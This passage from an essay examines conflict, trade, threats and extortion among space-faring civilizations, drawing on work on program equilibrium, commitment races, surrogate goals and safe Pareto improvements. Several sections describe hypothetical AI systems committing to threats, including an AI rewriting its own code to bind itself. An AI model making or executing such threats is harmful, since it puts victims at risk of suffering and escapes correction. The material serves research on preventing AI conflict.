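A flat border probably helps because neither side surrounds the other. Suppose B's territory is a ball with a radius of a billion light years and A holds everything around it. B holds 48 percent of the space within 100 million light years of a point on the border, but only 31 percent within a billion light years. B could match A in a short local war but would fall behind as reinforcements arrived from farther away. Borders curve around the civilization that started later, so it has more reason to want an early settlement.

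A scorched-earth policy reduces how much a defender must spend to deter an attack. In the earlier example, the territory is worth 100 units and an attacker must spend ten times as much as the defender, so the defender has to spend more than 10 units to make even a sure conquest unprofitable. If it can ruin 90 percent of the territory before losing it, just over 1 unit is enough. An attacker has some reason to believe the defender would do this, because it would destroy only what it was about to lose, although its own people might still live there.

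Sandberg thinks mutually assured destruction stops working at large enough scales. A civilization with thousands of galaxies would be very hard to destroy completely, so peace would have to depend on conquest not being worth the resources it takes.

### The waste that an agreement could avoid

If two civilizations draw their border where their frontiers meet, each can gain territory by expanding faster. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models where such a race could lead. Settlers land at an "oasis", such as a star system, build up their resources and launch "seeds" toward other oases. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first to land keeps it. Settlers who linger fall behind, so after enough generations the model's frontier consists only of groups that move as fast as they can sustain, whatever their founders valued.

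At the very front, only one seed from each oasis survives on average to settle another. If more survived, the settlers could launch earlier with fewer seeds and pull ahead, so competition uses up any surplus. Almost everything they build is lost on the way. If each seed has a one in a trillion chance of surviving a trip, an oasis has to launch a trillion. Seeds that typically travel twice as far before something destroys them would have a one in a million chance of surviving the same trip, and doubling the distance again would raise it to one in a thousand. Frontier settlers would therefore put enormous effort into making seeds tougher.

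Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. The settlers use whatever supports fast growth and abandon the rest, which could include most starlight and any matter that takes a long time to extract. Settlers who fall behind hurry after the frontier instead of building something lasting. A slower second wave might use what they left, but at 79 percent of the first wave's speed it would reach only about half as much volume.

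The result depends on a long series of fairly short trips, because selection needs many generations. Sandberg points out in *Space races* that his and Armstrong's plan to launch directly to distant galaxies has few generations and uses limited resources. Racing between galaxies might therefore waste much less than racing among settlers who hop from star to star.

An agreement could remove the reason to race by fixing everyone's share in advance, regardless of who arrives first. But those who broke it would be hard to catch. In an online discussion in March 1998, Hanson argued that property rights would slow the frontier down, and that the resources needed to catch anyone who slipped ahead would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. If catching settlers one generation ahead took ten times the resources they had used, catching those three generations ahead would take a thousand times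 as much. Wei Dai suggested that if each region had its own authority, regions would race only at their shared borders and leave their interiors alone. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long.

Aliens could hardly make such an agreement in time. In the earlier example of two civilizations a billion light years apart, B's settlers don't see signs of A until they are halfway through their advance to the border. Humanity's descendants could agree on shares before anyone left. Hanson (2008) writes that how they treat the frontier will depend on how strongly they coordinate during one crucial era.

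### Trade between different values

Once a border exists, the two sides might trade across it, though probably not in raw materials. Sandberg argues that these wouldn't be worth the energy needed to ship them so far. For example, accelerating a ton of hydrogen to half the speed of light takes about 22 times as much energy as fusing it would release. He expects trade in information and services instead. One such service is a promise to stop doing something. The other side could give territory in return, simply by leaving it for the first side to occupy.

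Suppose A and B hold 500 galaxies each. A cares only about how much it can produce, and its cheapest methods cause suffering. A ban on those methods would cost it 1 percent of its output. B cares about suffering wherever it happens, and would give up one of its own galaxies to end the suffering in ten of A's. With each side's values measured in galaxies, the possible deals look like this:

| Galaxies B hands over in return for a ban | Value to A | Value to B |
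|---|---|---|
| No deal and no ban | 500 | 450 |
| 10 | 504.9 | 490 |
| 27.5 | 522.2 | 472.5 |
| 50 | 544.5 | 450 |

A accepts any offer above about 5 galaxies, and B would give as many as 50. So B could end suffering in half of their combined territory by giving A as little as 1 or 2 percent of its own.

The two sides still have to agree on how many galaxies B gives A. Treutlein (2023) argues in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* that the Nash bargaining solution could serve as a focal point. This is the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal, and here B would give A about 27.5 galaxies. But using this solution also gives A a reason to make its methods crueler before the talks. If they were twice as cruel, having no deal would be worse for B, and the number of galaxies would rise to about 52.5.

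*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, examines how much such trade could achieve. It is mainly about human groups with advanced AI, but the reasoning also applies to civilizations. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. They think most people are unlikely to come to agree on what those futures are, so they put more hope in trade between a minority who care about the right things and everyone else.

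In the best case MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, most people want a pleasant version of ordinary life and a minority want as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and both would get almost everything they wanted. Two groups can also share the same resources if their goals are compatible. For example, a society of blissful, wise people might satisfy both those who value only bliss and those who mainly value wisdom. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to make contracts that nobody can break, which would remove a major obstacle to such deals.

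Trade achieves much less when both sides want to use the same matter for different things and each wants as much as possible. If two groups each want to fill the universe with worship of their own god, neither has anything to offer the other. The gains in the table exist because A doesn't mind the ban much and B minds the suffering a lot. If B also cared only about output, the two could only divide the galaxies.

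MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 percent of what it could be. He raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 percent because of the arguments in the essay, including those about trade. The new estimate is a judgment rather than a calculation, and it depends heavily on preventing threats. If a galaxy used to carry out threats created 100 times as much harm as another galaxy creates good, using 1 percent of all galaxies this way would cancel the good in the other 99 percent. Even if nobody carried out a threat, people unwilling to make threats could lose most of their resources to people who would. MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that all sides would accept a legal system that prevented threats, or that it would last.

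### Inspection and programs that read each other

B would have trouble checking whether A was obeying a ban in galaxies millions of light years away. It could send inspectors and hand over the promised territory in stages as their reports arrived. If the inspectors were 10 million light years from the border, A could cheat for 10 million years before B found out. That is a thousandth of a future lasting 10 billion years, so withholding even a modest amount of territory might be enough to deter A from cheating. This arrangement assumes that A lets the inspectors in, that it can't corrupt or deceive them, and that B always has something left to withhold.

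Parties that run on software might be able to inspect each other's decisions directly. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) describes program equilibrium, an idea from the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz. Each side hands its decision to a program that can read the other side's program before acting. Suppose both submit a program that keeps the peace if the other program is identical to itself and attacks otherwise. In the earlier gunslinger example, a surprise attack was worth 0.55 and an even split was worth 0.5. Here, a side that switched to an attacking program would get only 0.4, because the other program would detect the change and attack too, so neither side has a reason to switch.

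Tennenholtz's version is fragile because a program that behaves just as peacefully but has one extra character would count as hostile. Civilizations with different computers and languages would first have to agree on the program's exact text. DiGiovanni and Clifton build on later work by Caspar Oesterheld, in which programs respond to how the other side's program behaves, however its code is written.

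They also show how programs could help when each side has secrets. In their example, one country doesn't know whether its opponent is strong or weak, and the two may go to war because of it. The opponent could reveal its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. If a sneak attack gains 0.1 by hitting the right place and loses 0.2 by hitting the wrong one, guessing has an expected value of −0.05, so the first country won't attack without the inspectors' information. A strong opponent may therefore keep the inspectors out and fight a war that proof of its strength could have prevented.

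Conditional disclosure solves this problem. The opponent's program reveals its private information only to a program that is bound not to exploit it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, with such programs, any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if each side gets at least as much as it could get while the others were punishing it. These outcomes include ones with no wasteful war.

The proof assumes that both sides can read each other's programs and make commitments they can't escape, so DiGiovanni and Clifton treat its result as an upper limit on cooperation. Distance makes the first assumption especially doubtful. A civilization could easily transmit a copy of its program, but the receiver couldn't tell from ten light years away whether that program controlled the sender's weapons. Settlers at a shared border would have a better chance, because they could examine each other's machines.

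### Merging two sets of goals

The two sides could go further and build a single successor that pursued both sets of goals and controlled both sides' forces. If this worked, no separate party would be left to break the deal. The usual proposal is to have the successor maximize a weighted sum,

w × (value to A) + (1 − w) × (value to B),

where w is the weight on A's goals. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, recommends the same kind of sum for cooperating civilizations that never meet, with weights that give each of them equal gains. He acknowledges that it is hard to compare how much different agents value things.

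Small errors in the weights could have enormous effects. If both sides simply want as many galaxies as possible, a weight of 0.51 on A's goals would lead the successor to give A every galaxy. The weighted sum produces a moderate split only if each side values extra galaxies less the more it has. Otherwise the two sides would have to guarantee each other a minimum share.

Merging also assumes that both sides can check the successor's design and that everyone gives up their weapons to it. Settlers near the border might manage this within a few thousand years, but a distant home world would hear of the merger only long afterward and might reject it.

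### Agreements among many civilizations

Some writers imagine a "Galactic Club" of civilizations that share a set of rules. The zoo hypothesis, for example, claims that aliens have agreed not to contact Earth. A single member that disagreed could break such a rule by sending one message. Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, used a simulation to test whether civilizations in the Milky Way would start out with the same rules. He placed them at random between about 20,000 and 33,000 light years from the galaxy's center. A civilization joined an existing group if a signal from the group's founder could reach it before it developed its own technology, while both still existed. Otherwise it founded a new group.

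In most runs, several groups formed. A thousand civilizations that lasted about 100,000 years formed about three groups, even when they arose at nearly the same time, with a standard deviation of one million years. When the standard deviation was 100 million years, almost every civilization was on its own unless there were more than 300. A single group formed only if nearly all civilizations lived long and arose close together in time. Forgan is inconsistent about how long they had to live. He gives an average of at least 250,000 years in his results for 500 civilizations, but much more than a million years in his conclusions. One very old civilization wasn't enough to unite the galaxy. In *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011), Forgan had already argued that the first civilization's culture could dominate only if each civilization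 passed it to the next without a break.

Forgan's simulation covers only how groups begin. He notes that the groups could later negotiate a common policy, or that a dominant group could impose one. His civilizations also stay at home, whereas an expanding one could carry its rules across the galaxy as it settled. Branches of humanity would start as a single group in his sense, because they would all know Earth's rules before they left.

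In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) imagines an order on a far larger scale. He uses "cosmic host" for whatever beings have preferences that "dominate at the largest scale", such as galaxy-spanning civilizations, the makers of a simulation we live in, or gods. They might share norms because advanced societies come to want similar things, because they deal with each other, or because each predicts what the others will do. Bostrom argues that humanity, and any superintelligence it builds, should respect such norms for both prudential and moral reasons. For example, newcomers shouldn't insist on the voting system they think fairest, even though humanity would have an equal say with one vote per civilization and almost none with votes in proportion to energy.

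Bostrom also thinks humans would be easy to satisfy in a bargain, since most of us would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of a hundred. But his conclusion requires that powerful civilizations exist, that they agree on something that concerns us, and that we can find out what it is, all of which are uncertain. Bostrom accepts that the host's members might be in conflict, in which case there may be no common norms to follow. And if the strongest members simply imposed the norms, humanity would have a prudential reason to obey them but a much weaker moral one.

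Oesterheld's proposal concerns civilizations too far apart ever to exchange a signal. He begins with a game in which 20 people who think alike each choose, without communicating, either to take 5 dollars or to give 2 dollars to each of the others. If all take the money, each gets 5 dollars, and if all give, each gets 38. A person who expects the others to reason the same way has reason to give, because their own choice is evidence of what the others will choose. Oesterheld applies this to a civilization that has already ended nearly all the suffering within its reach. It could create art and happy lives that distant civilizations value, expecting that similar reasoners elsewhere, who care mostly about art, will reduce suffering where they live. The argument requires a universe large enough to contain such reasoners, some idea of what they value, and a disputed theory of rational choice in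 which an action can be worthwhile as evidence of something it doesn't cause. Treutlein finds that even if these conditions hold, the Nash bargaining solution is sometimes unstable, because some of the cooperators could do better by leaving the compromise and cooperating only with one another.

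## Threats and extortion as a source of suffering

The agreements described so far work by offering the other side something it wants, but a civilization could also get its way through threats. A threat is a conditional promise to do harm that the threatener would not otherwise do, made to change another's behavior. Extortion is the use of threats to gain resources. Threats cause suffering when a target refuses and the threatener carries them out. If every target gave in, threats would only move resources around.

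### How a threat differs from an offer and from war

Tobias Baumann points out in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that extortion and trade have the same payoff structure. In both, two parties bargain over a payment, and both do better if they agree than if they don't. The difference is that trade leaves both parties better off than if each had simply pursued its own goals, while extortion leaves the target worse off whether or not it pays.

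In the earlier example, B made a trade when it gave A galaxies to stop using cruel methods that saved resources, but any cruelty that A added to get more galaxies would be a threat. The default isn't always so clear. A law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency threatens an egoist who would otherwise walk past, but most people support it because they expect to gain from it.

Suffering in an ordinary war is mostly a by-product, because an attacker wants to take territory or disarm an enemy and often has no reason to cause more pain than that requires. A threatener also gains nothing from the harm itself, but the worse the threatened harm, the more the target will concede to avoid it.

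### Why threats could cause more suffering than battle

The threatener chooses a harm that the victim especially wants to prevent. Against a civilization that cares about suffering, the most effective threat might be to create vast numbers of minds and torture them. The threatener could do this on computers powered by its own stars, so no weapon would have to cross the space between galaxies, and the victim's dispersed habitats and defensive lasers would be useless. To stop it, the victim would have to conquer the threatener's territory, which would take a great deal of resources where defenders have the advantage.

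A threat to torture simulated minds works only if the target believes that those minds could suffer and cares about strangers. Most governments today would ignore such a threat, and threatening them with ordinary weapons would work better. Compassionate civilizations with a lot to give are the most vulnerable.

### When threats pay

Suppose a threatener demands 10 units of resources. If the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat half the time, which costs the threatener 1 and does 100 units of harm. If y is the share of targets that yield, the threatener's expected gain is

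10y − 0.5(1 − y).

This is positive when y is more than 0.5/10.5, or about 4.8 percent.

| Targets that yield | Threatener's expected gain | Expected harm per threat | Target's expected loss, including payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | −0.08 | None, because threats don't pay | 0 |
| 5% | 0.025 | 47.5 | 48 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 40 | 42 |
| 50% | 4.75 | 25 | 30 |
| 90% | 8.95 | 5 | 14 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 |

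Partial refusal is the most dangerous situation. If the share of targets that yield falls from 20 to 5 percent, threats still benefit the threatener, who carries out more of them. If it falls to 4 percent, threats no longer benefit the threatener and the harm disappears. But a target that has already received a threat loses 10 by yielding and an average of 50 by refusing, so each target has a reason to yield and leave refusing to others. The table shows the harm from a single threat, but larger gains would also attract more threateners.

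The threshold depends on the size of the demand. A target that expects to lose 50 by refusing might give up as much as 40, and a demand that large is profitable if just over 1 percent of targets yield. Retaliation raises the threshold. Baumann shows that a counterthreat certain to be carried out works like a larger loss to the threatener from carrying out the original threat. If the threatener lost another 9 units to retaliation, a demand for 10 would be profitable only if more than a third of targets yielded. Between galaxies, though, the distance that makes conquest difficult would also protect an extortionist from retaliation.

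In this model, all the harm comes from mistakenly threatening targets that won't yield. A threatener that knew which targets would yield would threaten only those and never have to carry out a threat. The danger is greatest when threateners know roughly how often targets yield but can't tell which ones will.

Baumann also asks whether a target could protect itself by splitting into many independent parts, which a civilization spread over many stars may do anyway. Suppose a threatener demands payment from 100 settlements and will do harm unless all of them pay. If each has a 95 percent chance of paying, the chance that all do is 0.6 percent. A threatener that understood this wouldn't make the threat, but one that didn't would probably have to choose between carrying it out and backing down. A threatener could instead target the settlements one at a time, which would work better if they couldn't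 join forces to punish it.

### Credibility across light lag

If two civilizations are 10 light years apart, a threatener would learn of a refusal 20 years after sending its threat, and the target would see the harm 10 years after that. Carrying out the threat after a refusal can't change the target's answer. The threatener might do it anyway to protect its reputation, but only if it expects to threaten others who will hear about it.

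Baumann notes that a threatener would struggle to show commitment to a threat it can carry out only long after the conflict is over. It could build a machine that carries out the threat automatically when a refusal arrives, but a target light years away couldn't easily confirm that the machine existed. A computer running suffering minds might give off the same waste heat as one doing arithmetic. The target could also pretend to comply, and the threatener wouldn't find out for years.

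Light lag should therefore make threats less common, because fewer targets would believe them. But it could make a genuine threat more dangerous, because a target who thinks the machine is a bluff will refuse, and the machine will then do the harm. Threateners could prove their intentions most easily at a shared border.

### Commitment races

Threateners gain by committing themselves before the target decides what to do, and targets gain by committing to refuse before anyone threatens them. Daniel Kokotajlo describes this race in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins because the other then has to swerve, but if both do this at the same moment, they crash.

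Kokotajlo argues that agents who judge actions only by their consequences will threaten anyone who might yield, and will yield to anyone who has already made a credible threat. The outcome depends on the order in which the agents learn about each other, so a civilization can win the race to commit by binding itself before it has thought about its rival, even if the rival is a billion years older. Each side therefore has a reason to commit itself when it knows least about the other.

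*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni 2026) gives the example of two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a disputed resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before they discover the conflict. Light lag makes this more likely. Suppose two civilizations each commit themselves at a random moment in the same century. If they are 10 light years apart, there is a 19 percent chance that both will do so before seeing the other's commitment, and if they are 100 or more light years apart, both certainly will.

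Each side could promise to drop its demand if it proved incompatible with the other's. But as DiGiovanni points out, the other side could exploit that promise by demanding more.

Good intentions may not prevent a clash either. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that bind themselves to punish bullies but have slightly different ideas of fairness. One thinks that asking for more than the Nash bargaining solution is bullying. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. When they meet years later, each regards the other's request as bullying, and their commitments lock them into all-out war.

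### Policies of never yielding

A threatener has nothing to gain by threatening a target that it knows will refuse. A policy of never yielding therefore works without the threatener's cooperation, as long as the threatener learns of the policy before committing to carry out its threat. The policy can also allow some exceptions. In the model above, the threatener would still lose resources on average if the target yielded to 4 percent of threats, chosen at random.

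The same idea can apply to ordinary bargaining. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) discusses a "Fair Policy", which makes a fair demand and rejects unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. Suppose an even split is fair, the other side demands 60 percent, and a failed negotiation leaves both with nothing. If the side using the policy accepts with a probability of 80 percent, the other side can expect only 48 percent of the resource, less than if it had asked for half.

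DiGiovanni objects that the policy works only if other agents choose their demands in response to it. They might not, because they don't want to be exploited, which is also why the agent using the policy doesn't adjust to them. Some may have committed to their demands long before, expecting most targets to give in.

When a threatener makes that mistake, a target that always refuses loses 50 per threat, compared with 10 for one that always yields. Refusing is therefore better only if it prevents more than 80 percent of the threats the target would otherwise receive. A threatener might also punish a target for having a policy of refusing, to discourage others from adopting it.

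Even if two agents could predict each other perfectly by reading each other's code, either might prevail. The target might deter the threat by binding itself to refuse, but the threatener might just as easily make the target yield by binding itself to carry out the threat. Baumann thinks neither result is obviously right. He also mentions an argument that the worse predictor has the advantage, because its rival can see its commitments and has to adapt to them. If so, a simple civilization that had bound itself to refuse might be safer from a vast one than its weakness suggests.

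### Surrogate goals

Another approach aims to make threats harmless even if someone carries them out. An agent adopts an extra goal, called a surrogate goal, so that threats will target that goal instead of what the agent originally cared about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann published the first article on it in 2017.

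Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives an example in which Alice fears that Bob will threaten to kill her unless she gives him money. She changes her goals so that she also strongly wants to prevent a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across from existing. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere, and if she refuses to pay and he makes it, she is still alive.

An agent with a surrogate goal can still be extorted, because it has to take threats against that goal as seriously as threats against its original goals. In the model with 20 percent of targets yielding, the target would still give up an average of 2 per threat. But the expected harm of 40 would fall on something it didn't originally care about, so its loss by its original standards would drop from 42 to 2. For example, a civilization that cared about suffering might adopt the goal of preventing others from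 wasting energy. A threatener could then threaten to waste its own fuel instead of threatening to cause suffering.

The threatener has no reason to object if the new threat works as often as the old one and it loses the same amount by carrying it out. If it loses slightly less, say 0.9 instead of 1, its expected gain rises from 1.6 to 1.64, which gives it a small reason to switch. Baumann wants surrogate goals to change the profitability of threats as little as possible. If they made threats less profitable, threateners might punish agents for adopting them, and if they made threats much more profitable, there would be more extortion.

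The threatener also has to believe that the new goal is real. If Bob thinks Alice is pretending to care about platinum spheres, he will keep threatening her life. Announcing a surrogate goal is easier before adopting it, because an agent that already has one would prefer to keep it secret. Baumann suggests that advanced AI systems could prove their goals by letting others run accurate simulations of them, or could have surrogate goals from the start. Such proof would be hard to provide over interstellar distances.

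Even a threatener that believed the surrogate goal was genuine might combine both threats to put more pressure on the target. Baumann recommends a surrogate harm that can grow without limit, so that a threatener can raise the stakes by threatening to make a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

The target also doesn't know how attractive each kind of threat is to a particular threatener, which Baumann describes as a key obstacle in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models the case in which only the threatener knows what it would lose by carrying out each kind. Suppose this loss is either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability and independently for each of the two kinds. The smaller loss averages 0.75, compared with 1 when only one kind is available, so threats become more attractive overall. In a quarter of cases,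 the original harm involves the smaller loss, so the threatener still threatens that harm.

Surrogate goals may also fail when several civilizations care about suffering. A threatener might still prefer to threaten suffering, because this puts pressure on all of them, while a threat against one civilization's surrogate goal puts pressure only on that civilization. These civilizations could solve the problem by choosing the same surrogate goal, but they would find it hard to agree on something so arbitrary without communicating.

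*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) tests whether language models can behave as if they had a surrogate goal. It uses 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the model's user, for example by promising to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the user's business. In a second version of each scenario, the threatener promises to burn the same amount of money instead. The aim was for the model to give in equally often in both versions.

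Simply instructing the models to do this worked poorly. Training a model on its own responses to ordinary threats worked much better, as did splitting the task into three prompts. With three prompts, the model first detected a threat to burn money, then translated it into the ordinary threat, and then responded to the translation without seeing the original. This method had the fewest side effects. In scenarios where money might burn for other reasons, it changed the models' choices by at most about 5 percent.

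Oesterheld and colleagues used models that are well out of date, such as GPT-4, and newer ones may follow the instruction better. Their experiment supports the claim that designers could build agents with surrogate goals. It doesn't test whether a threatener would switch to the harmless threat, because it included no threatener that could choose.

### Safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) generalizes the idea. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes nobody worse off. It is "safe" if this is guaranteed no matter how the parties would otherwise have bargained, so nobody has to estimate what would have happened without it.

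In their example, two countries want the same desert and let representatives decide whether to send an army.

| | B sends an army | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A sends an army** | War: −3 each | A gets 2, B gets 0 |
| **A holds back** | A gets 0, B gets 2 | 1 each |

The countries agree beforehand that neither will raise an army, so their representatives can only either send a leader to claim the desert or hold back. The countries also instruct them to act as if a clash between the two leaders were as bad as war. The new game has the same structure as the old one, so the representatives should play it the same way, but a clash is now harmless and its actual payoff is 1 to each country.

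In the equilibrium that treats both sides alike, each representative makes the aggressive choice a quarter of the time, so they clash one time in 16. This gives each country an average payoff of 0.75 in the original game and 1 in the new one. Neither country has to accept a smaller share of the desert when the two don't clash, so both should be willing to agree. Each country's instructions must apply only if the other gives the same ones, because a country with an army could invade a country without one.

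A threatener and its target could agree to replace torture with a harmless substitute that both would treat as equally bad. Similarly, Clifton suggests that the parties to a conflict could accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines when each side would choose to take part. In the paper's version, each side submits a program that makes its usual demand. If the demands are incompatible but both programs propose the same less destructive outcome, that outcome replaces the usual fight. Otherwise, they fight as usual. For example, one side might demand half of a resource while the other demands 80 percent and has a doomsday device. Their programs could both propose a fight without the device.

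DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each side would be willing to use such a program if it is sure that others won't punish it. With some further assumptions, each side would also accept a fallback that leaves it no worse off than the worst efficient deal. In a simple division, that deal means giving in completely. This could still be a terrible loss, but in the model of threats above it is worth −10, compared with −100 for a threat carried out.

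The proofs assume that both sides can read each other's programs exactly. Each side would also need to know what the other would have demanded without the agreement. Once the agreement makes a clash harmless, a side might raise its demand from 50 to 60 percent, as a driver with good insurance might take more risks. Its opponent would then do better to stay out of the agreement. A side could promise not to raise its demand, but it is hard to prove what it would have demanded without the agreement.

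Civilizations could also make these agreements impossible by acting too early. DiGiovanni gives the example of developers who forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed all humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The two sides might also insist on different improvements, which would create a new bargaining problem.

### Agreed bans on certain harms

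Civilizations could agree never to create certain kinds of suffering for any reason, instead of making threats harmless one at a time. Baumann argues that most agents have an interest in measures against extortion if they don't know whether they will be threateners or targets. When 20 percent of targets yield in the model, a threatener gains 1.6 and a target loses 42. An agent with an even chance of being either can expect to lose about 20, so it should welcome a ban.

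Civilizations that are sure they will never be targets don't need an agreement against extortion to protect themselves. A civilization that doesn't care about suffering has nothing to fear from a threat to create it, and would join only in return for something else. Each member could also leave enforcement to the others.

A ban on inflicting suffering would cover more than a ban on extortion. Civilizations that condemn extortion may still approve of retaliation, and a victim that tortured its attacker's people in revenge would cause just as much suffering. But a ban on inflicting suffering needs a definition of suffering that very different minds can accept, and inspectors who can recognize suffering inside a computer.

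Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study safe Pareto improvements based on promises that others can check afterward, such as promises to disarm. They find that even deciding whether such an improvement exists is computationally hard in some settings. For a ban on suffering, checking afterward may be too late, because light lag could hide a violation for millions of years.

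### How likely executed threats are

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often advanced civilizations would carry out threats. Extortion is fairly rare in most human societies, but one of the main reasons, according to Baumann, may be that the law punishes it, and civilizations in different galaxies would have no common police.

Ransom demands show what can happen when only some targets of extortion refuse to pay. According to Baumann, the major Western powers promised through the G8 not to pay ransoms to terrorists, but only the United States and Britain have kept the promise. In 2014 the Islamic State released several European hostages, reportedly for ransom, and murdered American and British ones. Refusing to pay didn't protect the American and British hostages, though it may have prevented other kidnappings.

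DiGiovanni disagrees with people who expect advanced agents to avoid threats because carrying one out leaves both sides worse off, arguing that a threat can be a sensible gamble beforehand and still end in an outcome both sides regret. In the model where 20 percent of targets yield, threateners carry out 40 percent of threats and gain nothing from the harm, yet making threats is profitable on average. DiGiovanni also doubts that all capable agents would settle on the same way of bargaining, because the best strategy depends on whom an agent expects to meet, and agents with different histories will expect different opponents.

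*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent AI could resist others' commitments by not simulating them until it had made its own. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that the proposed solution might keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from leading to disaster.

Kokotajlo considers the objection that threats and costly fights are rare among people today. He answers that an AI could commit itself for life by changing its own code, and could prove its commitment more easily than a person could. He gives the example of a toddler who threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which could have gone very badly if she had been able to bind herself to carrying out the threat. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against than humans are, or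 care less about their reputation. People also make brutal threats in places where nobody keeps order.

These replies do more to show that executed threats are possible than that they are likely. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, and DiGiovanni expects that intelligent agents will usually avoid catastrophic conflict and will probably use safe Pareto improvements without anyone's help. That seems reasonable for two mature civilizations that have had millions of years to think before they meet. The greater danger may come from commitments that a civilization or its AI systems made early in their history and that their successors can no longer undo.

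## Whether likely conflict makes humanity's expansion net negative

If expansion could lead civilizations to fight wars and carry out threats on a vast scale, humanity might do better to stay home, as Torres argues. But the galaxies that humanity left alone might not stay empty. The counterfactual value of expansion is the value of what our descendants would do with those galaxies, minus the value of what would happen there without them.

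### A sum for one unit of resources

Take one unit of resources, such as a galaxy, that our descendants would use if they expanded. The value of their having it is

value our descendants create − waste from conflict − suffering from war and threats − (share others would take × value others create).

Suppose our descendants would create 1 unit of value with it and others would create half as much. Conflict wastes 5 percent and causes suffering that cancels another 0.1. Without us, others would eventually take 80 percent of the resources. With these invented figures, expansion is worth

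1 − 0.05 − 0.1 − (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.45.

Someone who gives the suffering ten times as much weight gets the opposite verdict:

1 − 0.05 − 1 − (0.8 × 0.5) = −0.45.

Both sums are biased against expansion because they include our conflicts but leave out those the others would have without us. Suppose the others would also waste 5 percent of what they create and cause 0.1 of suffering per unit. Our expansion would then prevent 0.8 × (0.025 + 0.1) = 0.1 of harm, raising the first total to 0.55. With the heavier weight on suffering, it would prevent 0.8 × (0.025 + 1) = 0.82, raising the second total from −0.45 to 0.37.

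Therefore, only the suffering that our presence adds counts against expansion, though this could be a lot. Maxime Riché, whose 2025 series of posts begins with *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, quotes Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, as warning that more agents competing for the same region might lead to dangerous outcomes. Threats are a particular worry because a compassionate civilization's arrival could give its neighbors a reason to make them.

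The table starts from the corrected total of 0.55 and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Waste from conflict, with or without us | 0 to 37% | 0.58 to 0.36 |
| Share others would take | 0 to 100% | 0.85 to 0.48 |
| Suffering from conflict, equally bad with or without us | 0 to 1 | 0.57 to 0.37 |
| Suffering from conflict, only where we expand | 0 to 1 | 0.65 to −0.35 |
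| Value others create | −1 to 1 | 1.69 to 0.17 |
| Value our descendants create | −1 to 1 | −1.35 to 0.55 |

The 37 percent for waste comes from a deliberately crude model of total war in Cook's Center on Long-Term Risk report. In the model, all civilizations fight for everything, larger ones are more likely to win, and the winner gets only what it could have reached with no rivals. In the less crowded of the two worlds that Cook describes, a civilization from Earth would get 31 percent of the region in peace. In a total war, it would have about a 31 percent chance of winning 63 percent, or 20 percent on average. Waste on that scale still leaves the total positive. Only the value of our own descendants' future and the extra suffering that our presence causes can make it negative.

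If defense has the advantage between galaxies, as Millidge argues, war should be rare and most of the conflict terms shrink. Without any conflict the sum is just

value our descendants create − (share others would take × value others create) = 0.6.

If our descendants' future is good, humanity's expansion is net negative only if others would get at least 1.25 times as much value from the same resources. The main question is then whether we would use those resources better than whoever would come instead. Threats are an exception, because strong defenses don't stop them.

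### How much others would take

The 80 percent share is close to Riché's estimates. Riché's best guess in *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* (2025) is that if humanity never expanded, others would take 84 percent of the resources it would otherwise have used. A more conservative estimate is 64 percent. The lower figure comes from Finnveden's simulation, whose summary rounds it to about 70 percent. Riché got the higher figure by measuring areas on one of Cook's charts.

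Neither figure is an ordinary probability. Cook's chart gives extra weight to crowded worlds, because more copies of us would make the same decision there. Riché accepts that for someone who counts only the direct effects of their own choice, the share is at most 50 percent on Cook's model and 1 percent on Finnveden's. Riché's description of the hypothesis that others would take our place as 84 percent "representative of reality" is therefore misleading, because the figure is a guide to action for people who accept a disputed theory of choice.

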